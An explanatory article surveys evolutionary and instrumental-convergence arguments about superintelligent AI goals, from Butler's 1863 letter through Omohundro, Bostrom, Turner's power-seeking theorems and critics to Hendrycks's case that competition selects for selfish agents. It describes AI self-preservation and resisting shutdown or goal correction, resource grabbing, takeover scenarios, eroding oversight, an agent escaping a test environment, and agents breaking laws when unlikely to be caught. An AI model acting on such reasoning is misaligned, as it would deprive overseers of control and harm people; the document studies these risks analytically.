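# Evolutionary arguments about the goals of superintelligent AI, and whether selection favours social welfare

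## Natural selection, goals and social welfare: the basic ideas

Evolutionary arguments about artificial intelligence are predictions about what a very capable AI system would want, based on what is known about how living things came to have their goals. They are almost as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, and signed it "Cellarius". He predicted that machines would one day rule the earth and that people would fare rather well under them. The machines would "treat us kindly" because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, much as a farmer needs live cattle.

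It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. He wrote that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals, because people build more of the useful machines and let the others die out. He saw that this arrangement, and the machines' dependence on people, would last only until machines could reproduce without help. By the end of the letter, he was calling for the destruction of every machine.

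People still argue over Butler's guess, now applied to superintelligent AI, or systems that outperform humans at practically every intellectual task. Some writers expect selection to produce selfish systems that push aside what humans value, some expect it to favour cooperation, and others think engineered systems are too unlike evolved ones for the comparison to be very useful. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) introduce a mathematical model with Butler's sentence and find that machines' dependence on people can favour kindness, but only under conditions that may not last.

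### What natural selection needs

Natural selection is change in a population because some inherited variants leave more copies than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
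3. Parents' contributions to later generations correlate with those of their offspring (heredity).

While these hold, Lewontin wrote, the population will evolve.

Nothing in the list requires genes. Darwin worked out the theory without knowing about DNA, and Lewontin pointed out that the correlation between parent and offspring could equally come from culture. His own examples include purely chemical systems. Sol Spiegelman's research group put strands of RNA in a solution with an enzyme that copies them, and copying errors produced new variants, some of which copied faster. When the solution contained a substance that interferes with copying, a resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use and one divides faster, its share of the population rises.

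Later writers loosened the conditions further. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, noted that the trait has to be heritable but fitness doesn't have to be. If tall parents have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many children people have. Heritability only requires that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble random members of the population. Variation doesn't have to be random either, and biological theory doesn't need a sharp distinction between natural selection and selection by a breeder. These last two points matter for AI because engineers introduce changes on purpose and companies choose which systems to keep.

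The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes populations that meet Lewontin's three conditions and still do not evolve, because selection holds several variants in a stable balance. A more serious limitation for this report is that the conditions rule out very little. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so they cover dog breeding as well as selection in the wild. An AI industry in which humans decide which systems to copy could therefore meet all three, and so could an open network in which systems copy themselves and whatever survives spreads. We would expect these two processes to produce very different systems.

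### The arithmetic of selection

Fitness, in the sense used here, is the expected number of copies or descendants that a variant leaves. For two types that reproduce by simple copying, LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a chapter of a genetics textbook, derives a rule that fits on one line:

new share = old share × own fitness ÷ average fitness

The average weights each type's fitness by its current share. Only the ratio between the two fitnesses matters, so we can set one of them to 1.

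Suppose a new variant makes up 1% of a population and leaves 5% more copies per round than the old type. If the old type's fitness is 1, the variant's is 1.05. Average fitness is then 0.01 × 1.05 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.0005. The variant's share after one round is 0.01 × 1.05 ÷ 1.0005, or about 1.05%. Its share is 1.6% after ten rounds and just over 10% after fifty.

The ratio of the new type to the old starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 every round, so the two types are equally common when 1.05^*n* = 99, which gives *n* ≈ 94.2. The new type makes up 49.8% of the population after round 94 and 51.0% after round 95. It reaches 99% after about another 94 rounds.

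With human generations of 25 years, 94 rounds take more than two thousand years, but with one round a week they take less than two years. Hendrycks (2023) emphasises this difference in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, because AI developers, or AI systems themselves, could produce new versions very quickly.

The rule leaves out chance, which can eliminate a rare variant even if it is advantageous. The worked example also assumes that the 5% advantage stays constant as the variant spreads, but in real populations it often changes.

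### Why "fitter" does not mean "better for everyone"

The selection equation tracks shares, and a share can rise while the total does anything at all. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, works through a case in which a new type is 70% fitter than an old one and each starts with a million individuals. Perhaps the old type doubles to 2 million while the new one reaches 3.4 million. Or perhaps the total stays fixed at 2 million, and the new type's gain of some 259,000 is exactly the old type's loss. The new type ends with 63% of the population either way. Kokko also cites a long-running experiment with the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The evolved bacteria usually outnumber their ancestors when the two share a flask, yet they yield fewer cells than the ancestors did when each grows alone. (The evolved cells are larger, which is part of the reason.)

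Natural selection can leave every member of a population worse off. Crop plants compete for light, and a tall plant shades its neighbours. *Kin selection theory and the design of cooperative crops* (Biernaskie, 2022) sets out a simple model in which a plant's seed output is (*x* ÷ *y*) × (1 − *y*), where *x* is the plant's own competitiveness on a scale from 0 to 1 and *y* is the average for its group. The first term is the plant's share of the light, and the second is the productivity of the whole group, which falls as its members put more into competing. In a large field where every plant has a competitiveness of 0.2, each produces 0.8. A single plant at 0.4 barely shifts the average, so it produces about 1.6, twice as much as its neighbours, and its type spreads. Once the whole field is at 0.4, every plant produces only 0.6, even though selection favoured the fitter type throughout. The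 breeders of the Green Revolution, the twentieth-century drive to raise harvests, instead chose shorter, less competitive cereals, which gave more grain per field.

Some gene variants harm the organism that carries them. Lewontin describes one in house mice that gets into more than half of the successful sperm of males with one copy, even though mice with two copies die or cannot breed. It can drive a small population extinct.

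Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, proved that the direct effect of natural selection, with the surroundings held fixed, is to raise average fitness. But each individual's surroundings include the others, so they change as the winners spread, and average fitness can fall. *The purpose of adaptation* gives the example of selfishness. Selfish individuals do better and become more common, so everyone has more selfish neighbours and average fitness goes down.

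Fitness does not measure how well things are going. Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the one who lives it (PhilPapers, *Well-Being*). Social welfare here means how well the lives of all affected beings go, taken together. Economists such as Blackorby and Bossert call an evaluation "welfarist" when it ranks outcomes only by individuals' levels of well-being. Welfarists can still disagree about how to combine those levels, for instance whether to add them up or give extra weight to the worst off. They can also disagree about whose well-being counts, and much of the writing on AI counts only humans. Butler thought that human meat-eating had added to the happiness of farm animals "far more than it has detracted from it", and his picture of kindly machines rests on that comparison. Anyone who doubts his claim about sheep has reason to doubt it about people kept by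 machines in the same way.

Fitness and welfare can still go together. Hendrycks lists both being useful to people and merely appearing useful among the traits that would help an AI system to spread. Both traits enter the selection equation in the same way. Whether selection favours welfare or works against it depends on which traits lead to more copies in a given environment, so answering the question requires evidence about that environment.

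### How AI systems are made and copied

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights so that the outputs score better. A language model first trains on an enormous body of text by predicting the next word or fragment of a word. A program measures the error in each prediction, and a method called gradient descent calculates which way to adjust each weight to make the error slightly smaller. This process repeats a vast number of times. In the next stage, "post-training", developers train the model further on sample answers, on ratings from people or other models, and on tasks such as mathematics problems whose solutions a computer can check. Heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026* that much of the recent effort to improve models goes into this stage.

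Developers can write down the goals they want a model to have, but they cannot enter those goals directly into its weights. They choose the data and the scoring, and training strengthens whatever internal mechanisms produce high scores.

The finished weights are a file that is easy to copy, and a company deploys a model by running many copies at once. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI had roughly 10,000 AI agents working simultaneously on a single mathematics problem in September 2026. Developers also make new models from old ones, either by training an existing model further for a special purpose or by training a new one on its predecessor's outputs, which engineers call distillation. Even a model that starts from random numbers usually reuses code, data and methods from earlier ones, and Hendrycks counts this as inheritance too. A family of systems connected in these ways is a lineage.

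AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, though loosely in places. Models differ because companies train them differently and customers adapt them. Successors resemble their predecessors. Some lineages get more copies, computing power and imitators than others, and companies retire the rest. Boudry and Friederich point out that AI developers borrow freely from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and that new designs can differ greatly from earlier ones, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds in small steps. They also stress that, so far, people decide which systems to build and release.

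The points above concern competition between systems, which differs from what happens inside a single training run. Gradient descent keeps changing one set of weights, with no population of rivals leaving offspring. Like natural selection, it keeps what works regardless of why it works, but it doesn't literally meet Lewontin's conditions. The claim that training is like evolution is therefore an analogy, and it can fail in more ways than the claim that AI lineages actually undergo selection.

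### Three claims that people run together

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. People who discuss AI in evolutionary terms tend to confuse three claims about where worrying goals, final or instrumental, might come from.

Any system that is good at pursuing goals will seek certain means, whatever its final goal. For example, staying switched on and having more computing power would help a system whether its final goal was to prove theorems or to sell shoes. This is called instrumental convergence. It does not depend on evolution, and would apply even to a single machine with no ancestors or rivals, provided the machine could plan.

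(b) Selection among competing AI systems shapes their goals. Hendrycks argues that this competition will favour selfish systems, meaning those whose behaviour spreads them at others' expense, whatever the motive. A system that happens to be hard to switch off may outlast its rivals without planning to survive. The argument requires a population of systems, copying, and enough rounds of selection for small advantages to add up.

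(c) Training resembles evolution, so it will instil goals as unreliably as evolution did. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, and one result was an appetite for sugar and fat. This appetite helped people reproduce while food was scarce, but it makes them ill where food is plentiful. It is a proxy goal, one that accompanied success in the past but may not do so later. The fear is that an AI model will pick up proxy goals in training and that nobody will notice until circumstances change.

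Each claim can be true while the others are false. If developers learned to instil exactly the goals they intended, (c) would fail, but a system designed to cure disease would still have a reason to avoid being switched off, and less scrupulous developers might still outcompete careful ones. If one company built the only advanced AI and never made a second version, (b) would have nothing to apply to, but the other two claims would be unaffected.

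In practice, people don't always distinguish these claims. Boudry and Friederich quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that "if AGIs are not programmed correctly", evolution will favour those that put their own survival first. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.) The first half of his statement is about developers failing to instil the right goals, and the second is about competition between the resulting systems.

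Reassuring arguments also blur the distinction between (a) and (b). *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) holds that a desire for domination is typical of creatures that evolved by competing for resources, whereas people select AI for being useful, so nobody need worry that AI will want to enslave or exterminate humanity. This is Butler's remark about usefulness without his second thoughts about machines that reproduce by themselves. It has force against (b) as long as people do the selecting and can tell a useful system from one that only looks useful. It does not answer (a), which does not depend on how a system came to have its goals.

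## The argument that almost any goal leads to self-preservation and resource-seeking

The best-known argument that a superintelligent AI would protect itself and gather resources is called instrumental convergence. It starts from what an agent needs to achieve a goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. More computers would improve its play, so it also has a reason to acquire them, even if they belong to someone else.

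### From a goal to its means

Omohundro derived the other drives in a 2008 lecture, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A system that can rewrite its own software will look for improvements, because it benefits from each one for as long as it runs. But a rewrite that slightly changed its goals would direct all its later efforts toward goals other than its current ones. It therefore has a reason to work out exactly what its goals are and to protect them.

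A self-improving AI also has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up anywhere better. Omohundro expects the AI to remove such inconsistencies until it maximises expected utility. It would then score every possible result of an action, weight each score by how likely the result is, and take the action with the highest total.

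The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument the form that most people now discuss in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. He also coined the term "instrumental convergence" and discussed five intermediate goals that agents with very different final goals would share.

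| Means | Why it helps with most goals | When it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | An agent that is still around can keep working toward its goal | The goal lies wholly in the near future, or a copy could do the work |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self with other goals would work for those instead | Others will only make deals with an agent that adopts a goal they trust |
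| Better reasoning and more knowledge | Better decisions make success more likely | Learning costs more than it is worth, or good advice is available |
| Better technology | The same inputs yield more of what the agent wants | Development costs more than the agent would gain |
| More resources | Matter, energy and computing power can serve nearly any project | Resources are expensive to reach, or rivals already hold them |

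One of Bostrom's exceptions is the sea squirt. When young, it swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. Bostrom also doubts Omohundro's view that every agent has to remove its inconsistencies, because an agent loses little if it never meets anyone who exploits them.

Resources are the most troubling item in the table because even an AI with a modest goal may keep seeking more of them. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check that they meet the specification, and then to check again, because each check makes success slightly more certain. It never has a reason to stop if using more resources has no drawback for it and it has no better use for them.

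Such a machine could harm people without disliking them, because they consist of matter it could use and might get in its way. Bostrom adds that it might cooperate with people while that served its goal, and turn on them once it didn't. An AI's good behaviour while it depends on people is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave later. The same difficulty applies to Butler's hopes for kindly machines.

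### Counting goals

Bostrom's "wide range" of goals is vague. Turner, Smith and colleagues made it precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) by asking which actions are best for most of the goals an agent could have.

Suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of four states. If it switches off, it ends up in D. If it stays on, it can choose A, B or C. A goal gives each state a score, and we draw the four scores at random from the same range. Each state is equally likely to score highest, so switching off is best for a quarter of goals and staying on is best for the other three quarters. If staying on kept a thousand states open instead of three, it would be best for 99.9% of goals.

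Turner and colleagues don't need the random draw. Any four different scores, say 10, 6, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. D gets the 10 in 6 of these, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. Whenever a goal favours switching off, swapping the scores of D and A produces a goal that favours staying on, so goals that favour switching off can never be a majority. The general theorem applies this swap to much larger environments. If the long-run outcomes available after one choice include a relabelled copy of those available after another, at least as many rearrangements of any goal favour the first choice as favour the second.

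"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as, roughly, the average score of the best outcome an agent can still reach. If scores are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, this average is 1/2 for an agent that can reach only one state, 2/3 for an agent that can choose between two, and 3/4 for an agent that can choose among three. The paper also applies its theorem to the video game Pac-Man, where a ghost's touch ends the game. Most possible scoring rules for the maze favour not dying at once, even though few resemble the game's real one.

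The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- The agent always acts optimally, in a world with a finite number of states that it can observe fully.
- Its goal is a score for each state, and for the shutdown result it cares only about its average score over unlimited time.
- Shutdown is a state that it can never leave.
- Every rearrangement of the scores counts equally.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good goals rather than picking them at random. They describe one environment in which pursuing most goals directly works better than gaining power first. They also conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

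Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had already modelled resources directly in 2015. As the philosopher Thorstad (2024) explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the agent in their model divides the universe into regions and gives each one a weight. It can burn a unit of order in one region and use the energy to create a unit in another. If the region where humans live has a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 2, the agent gains from every unit it moves, so it strips the human region of order.

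Thorstad replies that designers could give the human region the larger weight. The agent would then bring resources to people from everywhere else. This answers only part of the worry, because an agent that cares about a region will fill it with whatever the agent values, which may not be what the people living there want.

### Useful, pursued, or pursued at any cost

People may not pursue something just because it would be useful. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Bostrom moves from "would help" to "likely to be pursued" in a single sentence of his definition.

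Gallow tests the second claim with an imaginary superintelligence whose desires we draw at random. In a one-off choice between two options, it is equally likely to choose either, whatever they are. With more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose those whose results are more predictable. In one example with three options, the chances are 38%, 33% and 29%. When one choice leads to another, it also tends to keep its current desires, at least in simple cases, and to favour options that lead to further choices. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence.

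This is compatible with the three-quarters example. If staying on led to one fixed outcome, the odds between staying on and switching off would be even. Staying on has an advantage entirely because of the later choice among A, B and C. Gallow separates survival from choice with a game of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or pull the trigger, which carries a one-in-six chance of death and, if the agent survives, presents the same choice again. Most random desires favour pulling the trigger, because it can lead to more choices.

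One can reply that shutdown normally ends all of an agent's later choices, so Gallow's bias favours avoiding it, as Bostrom's does. Gallow's bias toward keeping desires also favours avoiding shutdown, since people may want to switch an AI off in order to change its goals. Random desires are also a poor guide to the goals people would give an AI, because a random goal scores every state of the world separately, with no pattern. Curing a disease and running a profitable company both take money and computing power, so resources may be useful for a larger share of realistic goals than of random ones. But realistic goals can also include concern for other people, which random ones almost never do.

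*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. Tarsney also models an agent with a random goal, but defines power more generally than Turner and colleagues, and finds that power is useful for most goals. But two options often can't be ranked by power until we know what the agent wants. For example, whether a fortune or a loyal army gives an agent more power depends on what it is trying to do. The ranking becomes clearer as an agent gets close to absolute power, because an option that lets it bring about any outcome is at least as good as the alternatives, whatever its goal. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power than that of agents in general.

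Even an agent that pursues power may stop well short of causing a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would serve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Predicting disaster requires showing that AI agents would want power so much, and care about people so little, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments show this.

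He also criticises the method of counting states. Suppose we replace the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. In the four-state example, staying in the real world offers three states. If Dreamland has nine, the counting argument predicts that three quarters of random goals will favour Dreamland. If that prediction is right, the danger has an easy fix. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see the dream states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to shutdown too.

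The fractions seem to depend on how one divides up the world, so three quarters probably shouldn't be read as a forecast. But Omohundro's chess robot argument doesn't depend on counting. The robot would refuse Dreamland for the same reason it would refuse shutdown, because it couldn't play chess in either case.

Thorstad's point about competing values is harder to answer because it depends on which final goals an AI has. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that a language model can recognise an absurd reading of its instructions, but a model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real power. Experiments on trained models give better evidence of that.

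Whether self-protection and resource-gathering harm social welfare therefore depends on the agent's final goal. They would help with a wide range of final goals, including everyone's welfare. They threaten anyone the final goal leaves out or gives too little weight. An agent with a slightly mistaken idea of welfare would also be a problem, because it would have a reason to resist correction.

### Does an AI need evolved drives, or goals of its own?

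The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed fears of an AI takeover in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that natural selection gave animals a drive to survive, and that AI has not gone through natural selection. In their view, intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to dominate.

As a claim about final goals, Zador and LeCun's objection is close to Bostrom's own view that an artificial mind need not care about food, injury, reputation or anything else that evolved creatures care about. But the chess robot seeks to survive only as a means to its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro complained that critics kept telling him his argument "only applies to evolved systems", when it applies to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including committees and companies. Turner and colleagues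 cite Zador and LeCun among the sceptics they set out to answer, and their proof does not assume that the agent evolved. The objection works against people who expect AI to inherit an animal's urge to dominate, but it doesn't rule out self-preservation in an agent that plans ahead.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry questions whether AI systems have goals in the relevant sense, and answers the title's question with "nothing much". He thinks the word "goal" covers two different things. An animal carries a bundle of drives into every situation, tied to a sense of self and an impulse to preserve it, whereas an AI system has a narrow target that depends on the context and involves no self. A language model does nothing until someone gives it a task. Boudry also quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who notes that a single AI product may consist of dozens of models that start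 up for one task and then vanish, with no lasting entity behind them.

Boudry applies the same reasoning to deception. A moth with deceptive wing markings knows nothing about them, but successful deception benefits its genes by leaving more copies of them. A deployed language model gains no copies by fooling a user, so Boudry thinks its false statements only appear to be deception.

Boudry's case is persuasive about motives but less so about behaviour. The instrumental argument only requires a system that chooses actions for their expected effects, and an AI agent that deletes someone's files does the same harm whether or not it has a self. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Boudry criticises, argues that talking about AI systems' motives helps to predict what they do. One reader of his essay cites an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated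 test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The reader argues that the agent needed no malice to do this, only competence at what it was optimising.

Boudry and Bostrom agree more than they seem to about when AI becomes dangerous. Bostrom derives self-preservation only for an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future", so his argument barely applies to a model that answers one question and stops. The danger therefore largely depends on whether people build systems that pursue goals over long periods. Tarsney expects them to, because an AI that can carry out complex plans by itself can replace human labour. Another of Boudry's readers notes that the length of the tasks AI agents can handle has been doubling about every seven months. These developments move AI closer to the kind of agent Bostrom described, though they do not give it an animal's will to live.

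### Can selection rule out a final goal?

Berglas argues in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* that in a competitive world every agent has one ultimate goal, which is to exist. He imagines several superintelligences that make paperclips. An error causes one of them to lose interest in paperclips, leaving it with only the goal of existing. Because it no longer wastes effort on making paperclips, it displaces the others over time. He compares giving an AI any other goal to balancing a pencil on its point, which may stay up for a long time but won't right itself once it falls.

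Berglas's title overstates his result. Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and he says in a footnote that it doesn't imply that any given combination would be easy to build. An intelligent paperclip-maker is still possible even if it would lose to its rivals. Berglas also describes a result of selection as a "goal". Apple trees that bore good fruit left more descendants without trying to.

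People on the other side make a similar leap from "any goal is possible" to "any goal is equally likely". Gallow grants this step for the sake of argument and so draws desires at random, but he says it is fair to doubt it, since an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. An AI's goals depend on how people build and train it. Some writers also think that intelligence tends to bring moral goals, which would make some combinations of intelligence and goals rare but not impossible.

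Berglas's argument has some force as a claim about which goals persist, but how much depends on how far a goal slows its owner's growth. In the previous section's example, a variant with a 5% advantage grew from 1% of the population to half in about 94 rounds. If making paperclips slows an AI's growth by only 0.1%, a rival without that goal would need about 4,600 rounds to make the same gain. A far-sighted paperclip-maker could remove almost all of this disadvantage by putting off paperclips until it had beaten its rivals. Instrumental convergence thus weakens selection against unusual goals, because agents with different goals would compete in much the same way. This protects both kind and cruel goals, provided that the agents can delay acting on them. Selection would act more strongly against a goal that requires helping people during the competition.

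An AI that protected its goals would also check its copies for changes, which would make Berglas's random error less likely. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question whether a rational agent would protect its goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they argue that an agent that abandons its goal has not failed to take the means to that goal, because it no longer has it. Their argument shows that dropping a goal need not be irrational. But an agent that still wants paperclips, and can see that a change would lead to fewer of them, has a reason to prevent the change. Gallow's bias toward keeping desires comes from this kind of comparison.

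Berglas accepts that selection works differently while people are in control. The paperclip-maker survives because its owners want paperclips, and a goal of making people happy could help a system survive in the same way. His prediction applies only once humans no longer decide which systems run, and only if many systems then compete and their copies differ in their goals. A single AI that had already defeated its competitors could keep a pointless goal as long as it copied itself accurately.

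## The argument that competition among AIs selects for selfishness

Nick Bostrom in 2004 and Hendrycks in 2023 each argued at greater length that the future could meet Berglas's conditions, and that most people would hate the result. Bostrom's main example was copies of human minds. Hendrycks wrote about AI agents that companies and governments would want to use.

### Worlds with nobody to enjoy them

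Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gives two reasons to doubt that evolution will go on improving things, even though it has produced minds, language and science. The first is that this good record might be luck. Even if life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent beings evolved, those on the remaining planets would look back on a long history of success. The second is that even if progress so far was inevitable, the trend could reverse.

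Bostrom's first example involves "uploads", detailed scans of human brains that run as computer programs. Uploads can copy themselves, and engineers eventually learn to separate out parts of one mind and connect them to parts of others. An upload that needs to do its accounts can then rent an arithmetic module, and later hire modules to choose its words and run its life. Some uploads would rather do these things themselves, but more efficient ones outcompete them. In the end there may be no human-like minds left, and possibly nothing conscious at all. Bostrom objects to this outcome because an enormously rich society would contain nobody who could benefit from it, not because machines would have replaced biological humans.

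In his second example, the workers stay conscious but have no fun. People enjoy music, jokes, sex and friendship because a taste for such things helped their ancestors, or at least did them no harm. In a future economy, the fittest workers might do repetitive work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom thinks this is hard to imagine in rich countries because human desires are not adapted to current conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could find, and very few men do. People also reproduce slowly. For both reasons, the world economy has long grown faster than the population, raising average incomes. Uploads could double their numbers in days, and no economy grows that fast. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until most uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves.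 Settling space would only delay this, because even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light gains resources more slowly than a steadily doubling population uses them.

Bostrom isn't convinced that play and art would survive as ways to advertise ability. Some human display may work like a peacock's tail, which is useless except as proof that its owner is healthy enough to carry it. But much animal display exists to attract mates, which uploads don't need, and an auditor could check an upload's abilities using fewer resources than a display would take. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest, where rival chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth.

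Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and their interests "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. His argument that they would lose has five premises:

1. Minds can be copied and altered, and some variants spend nothing on experiences or activities that are valuable only in themselves.
2. Those variants are more productive than eudaemonic agents.
3. More productive agents multiply faster or gather more wealth.
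4. Nobody can keep such variants from appearing.
5. Nobody changes the rules so that a eudaemonic way of life pays.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and Bostrom claims only that we can't rule it out. A mathematics module might work well only with the language module it developed alongside, in which case whole minds would outcompete assembled ones. Companies face a similar choice between hiring staff and buying in services, and he mentions the large economic literature on that choice without discussing it. He doesn't predict which world we will get, and he sees no strong reason to think that evolution leads to assembled minds by default, or to think that it doesn't.

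"Outcompeted" can also mean two things. Eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world shrinks. Suppose they start with 99% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 1% a year while their rivals' grows by 2%. The rivals own half of all wealth after about 466 years, but by then the eudaemonic agents are roughly a hundred times richer than at the start. Bostrom thinks even this second outcome would be a disaster in the long run, because the rivals would use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. That is a moral judgement, and someone who mainly wants existing people and their descendants to be safe and comfortable could reasonably find the outcome acceptable.

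### Why Bostrom thinks only a single authority could prevent this

Preventing dangerous variants from arising would require a society in which nobody experiments and nothing changes. A computer can catch copying errors by checking each copy against the original before running it, but new kinds of agent also come from learning, growing up, adding abilities, combining modules and picking up ideas. Prevention would also be too late, since some people alive today would happily give up leisure and make thousands of copies of themselves. Bostrom still sees a use for narrower bans, such as a law against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

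He prefers to change which agents are fit. Governments already do this whenever a law makes one way of life cheaper than another. They could tax outsourcing and use the money to subsidise eudaemonic minds. This would limit outsourcing to the jobs where it helps most. Agents without inner lives could still exist, and might even be useful, as long as they didn't take over the space eudaemonic agents need.

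Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that the market would preserve eudaemonic life without help, even though anyone who values a rich inner life can spend money on having one. The more productive agents might rob the others, openly or by lobbying for unfair laws, and nobody yet owns the resources of space. Eudaemonic agents might change their minds over time, or have offspring who don't share their values. And even if many people want eudaemonic life to continue, each might leave the others to pay for it.

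A single country can't solve the problem by taxing its own outsourcers, because it would grow more slowly than countries without the tax. Selection would then act between countries instead of between individuals. Governments that foresaw this might drop the policy long before other countries overtook them. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one independent decision-maker at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or a shared moral code that enforced itself. He concedes that a singleton could also make oppression global and permanent.

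Bostrom may have overlooked another way to stop competition from deciding the future. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists three conditions that could each do this: a world government, strong agreements among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include many such agreements, but it doesn't cover the advantage for defenders. A country that nobody can conquer would survive even if it were less productive than others, though its share of the world might still shrink.

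Assadi also shows how to turn this into a rough probability. Suppose someone thinks each condition has a 60% chance of being absent, given that the earlier ones are absent. The chance that all three are absent is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If competition always wins in that case, the chance of a future that almost nobody would have chosen is at least that high. Such a future need not be bad, but farming is a discouraging precedent. It produced more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming groups grew larger and took the land, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the people they displaced.

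The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, thinks the drawbacks of Bostrom's kind of solution are too great. Keeping a civilisation's values fixed would require a strong government over all of it, and would work only until the civilisation met aliens who had gone on competing. He also expects a civilisation that keeps its old values in a changing universe to decay slowly and lose influence.

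### Hendrycks's version: companies, armies and their agents

Bostrom's examples depend on technology that nobody has built. Hendrycks needs only organisations that want to beat one another and AI agents good enough to help them do it. His argument also has five main steps:

1. AI agents will differ, will resemble their predecessors and will spread at different rates.
2. Competition will push organisations to adopt the most effective agents and to supervise them less.
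3. Agents with weaker scruples will tend to be more effective.
4. New generations will come so quickly, and AIs will do so much of the design work, that people won't be able to correct the drift.
5. The things that make cooperation pay among people won't protect people from AIs.

The first step is the least controversial, since AI development already loosely meets Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks expects AIs to remain varied because he doubts that a single all-powerful AI will suddenly appear in an otherwise ordinary world. An army and a marketing firm will adapt an agent differently because they want different things from it. Variety is also useful, since a group of varied systems tends to make fewer mistakes than a single system. Some agents will outlast others simply because daily operations depend on them so much that switching them off would be inconvenient.

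Hendrycks expects human supervision of AI to decline gradually. At first, a company gives its AI detailed instructions for each advertisement and checks the results. After a year without trouble, it asks for a whole campaign and stops checking. Later it hands over a bank account and the power to hire and fire, because its competitors have done so. In war, the pressure could be much greater. He imagines commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they use them, and certain defeat if they don't. They might well take the risk, even if losing control could kill everyone.

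The third step is that an agent free to break rules has an advantage over one that isn't. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law. If it chooses wisely, it will never make less money than the first and will sometimes make more. If a crime would bring in $100,000, the chance of being caught is 10%, and the company keeps the money either way, the fine has to be more than $1 million to make the crime unprofitable on average.

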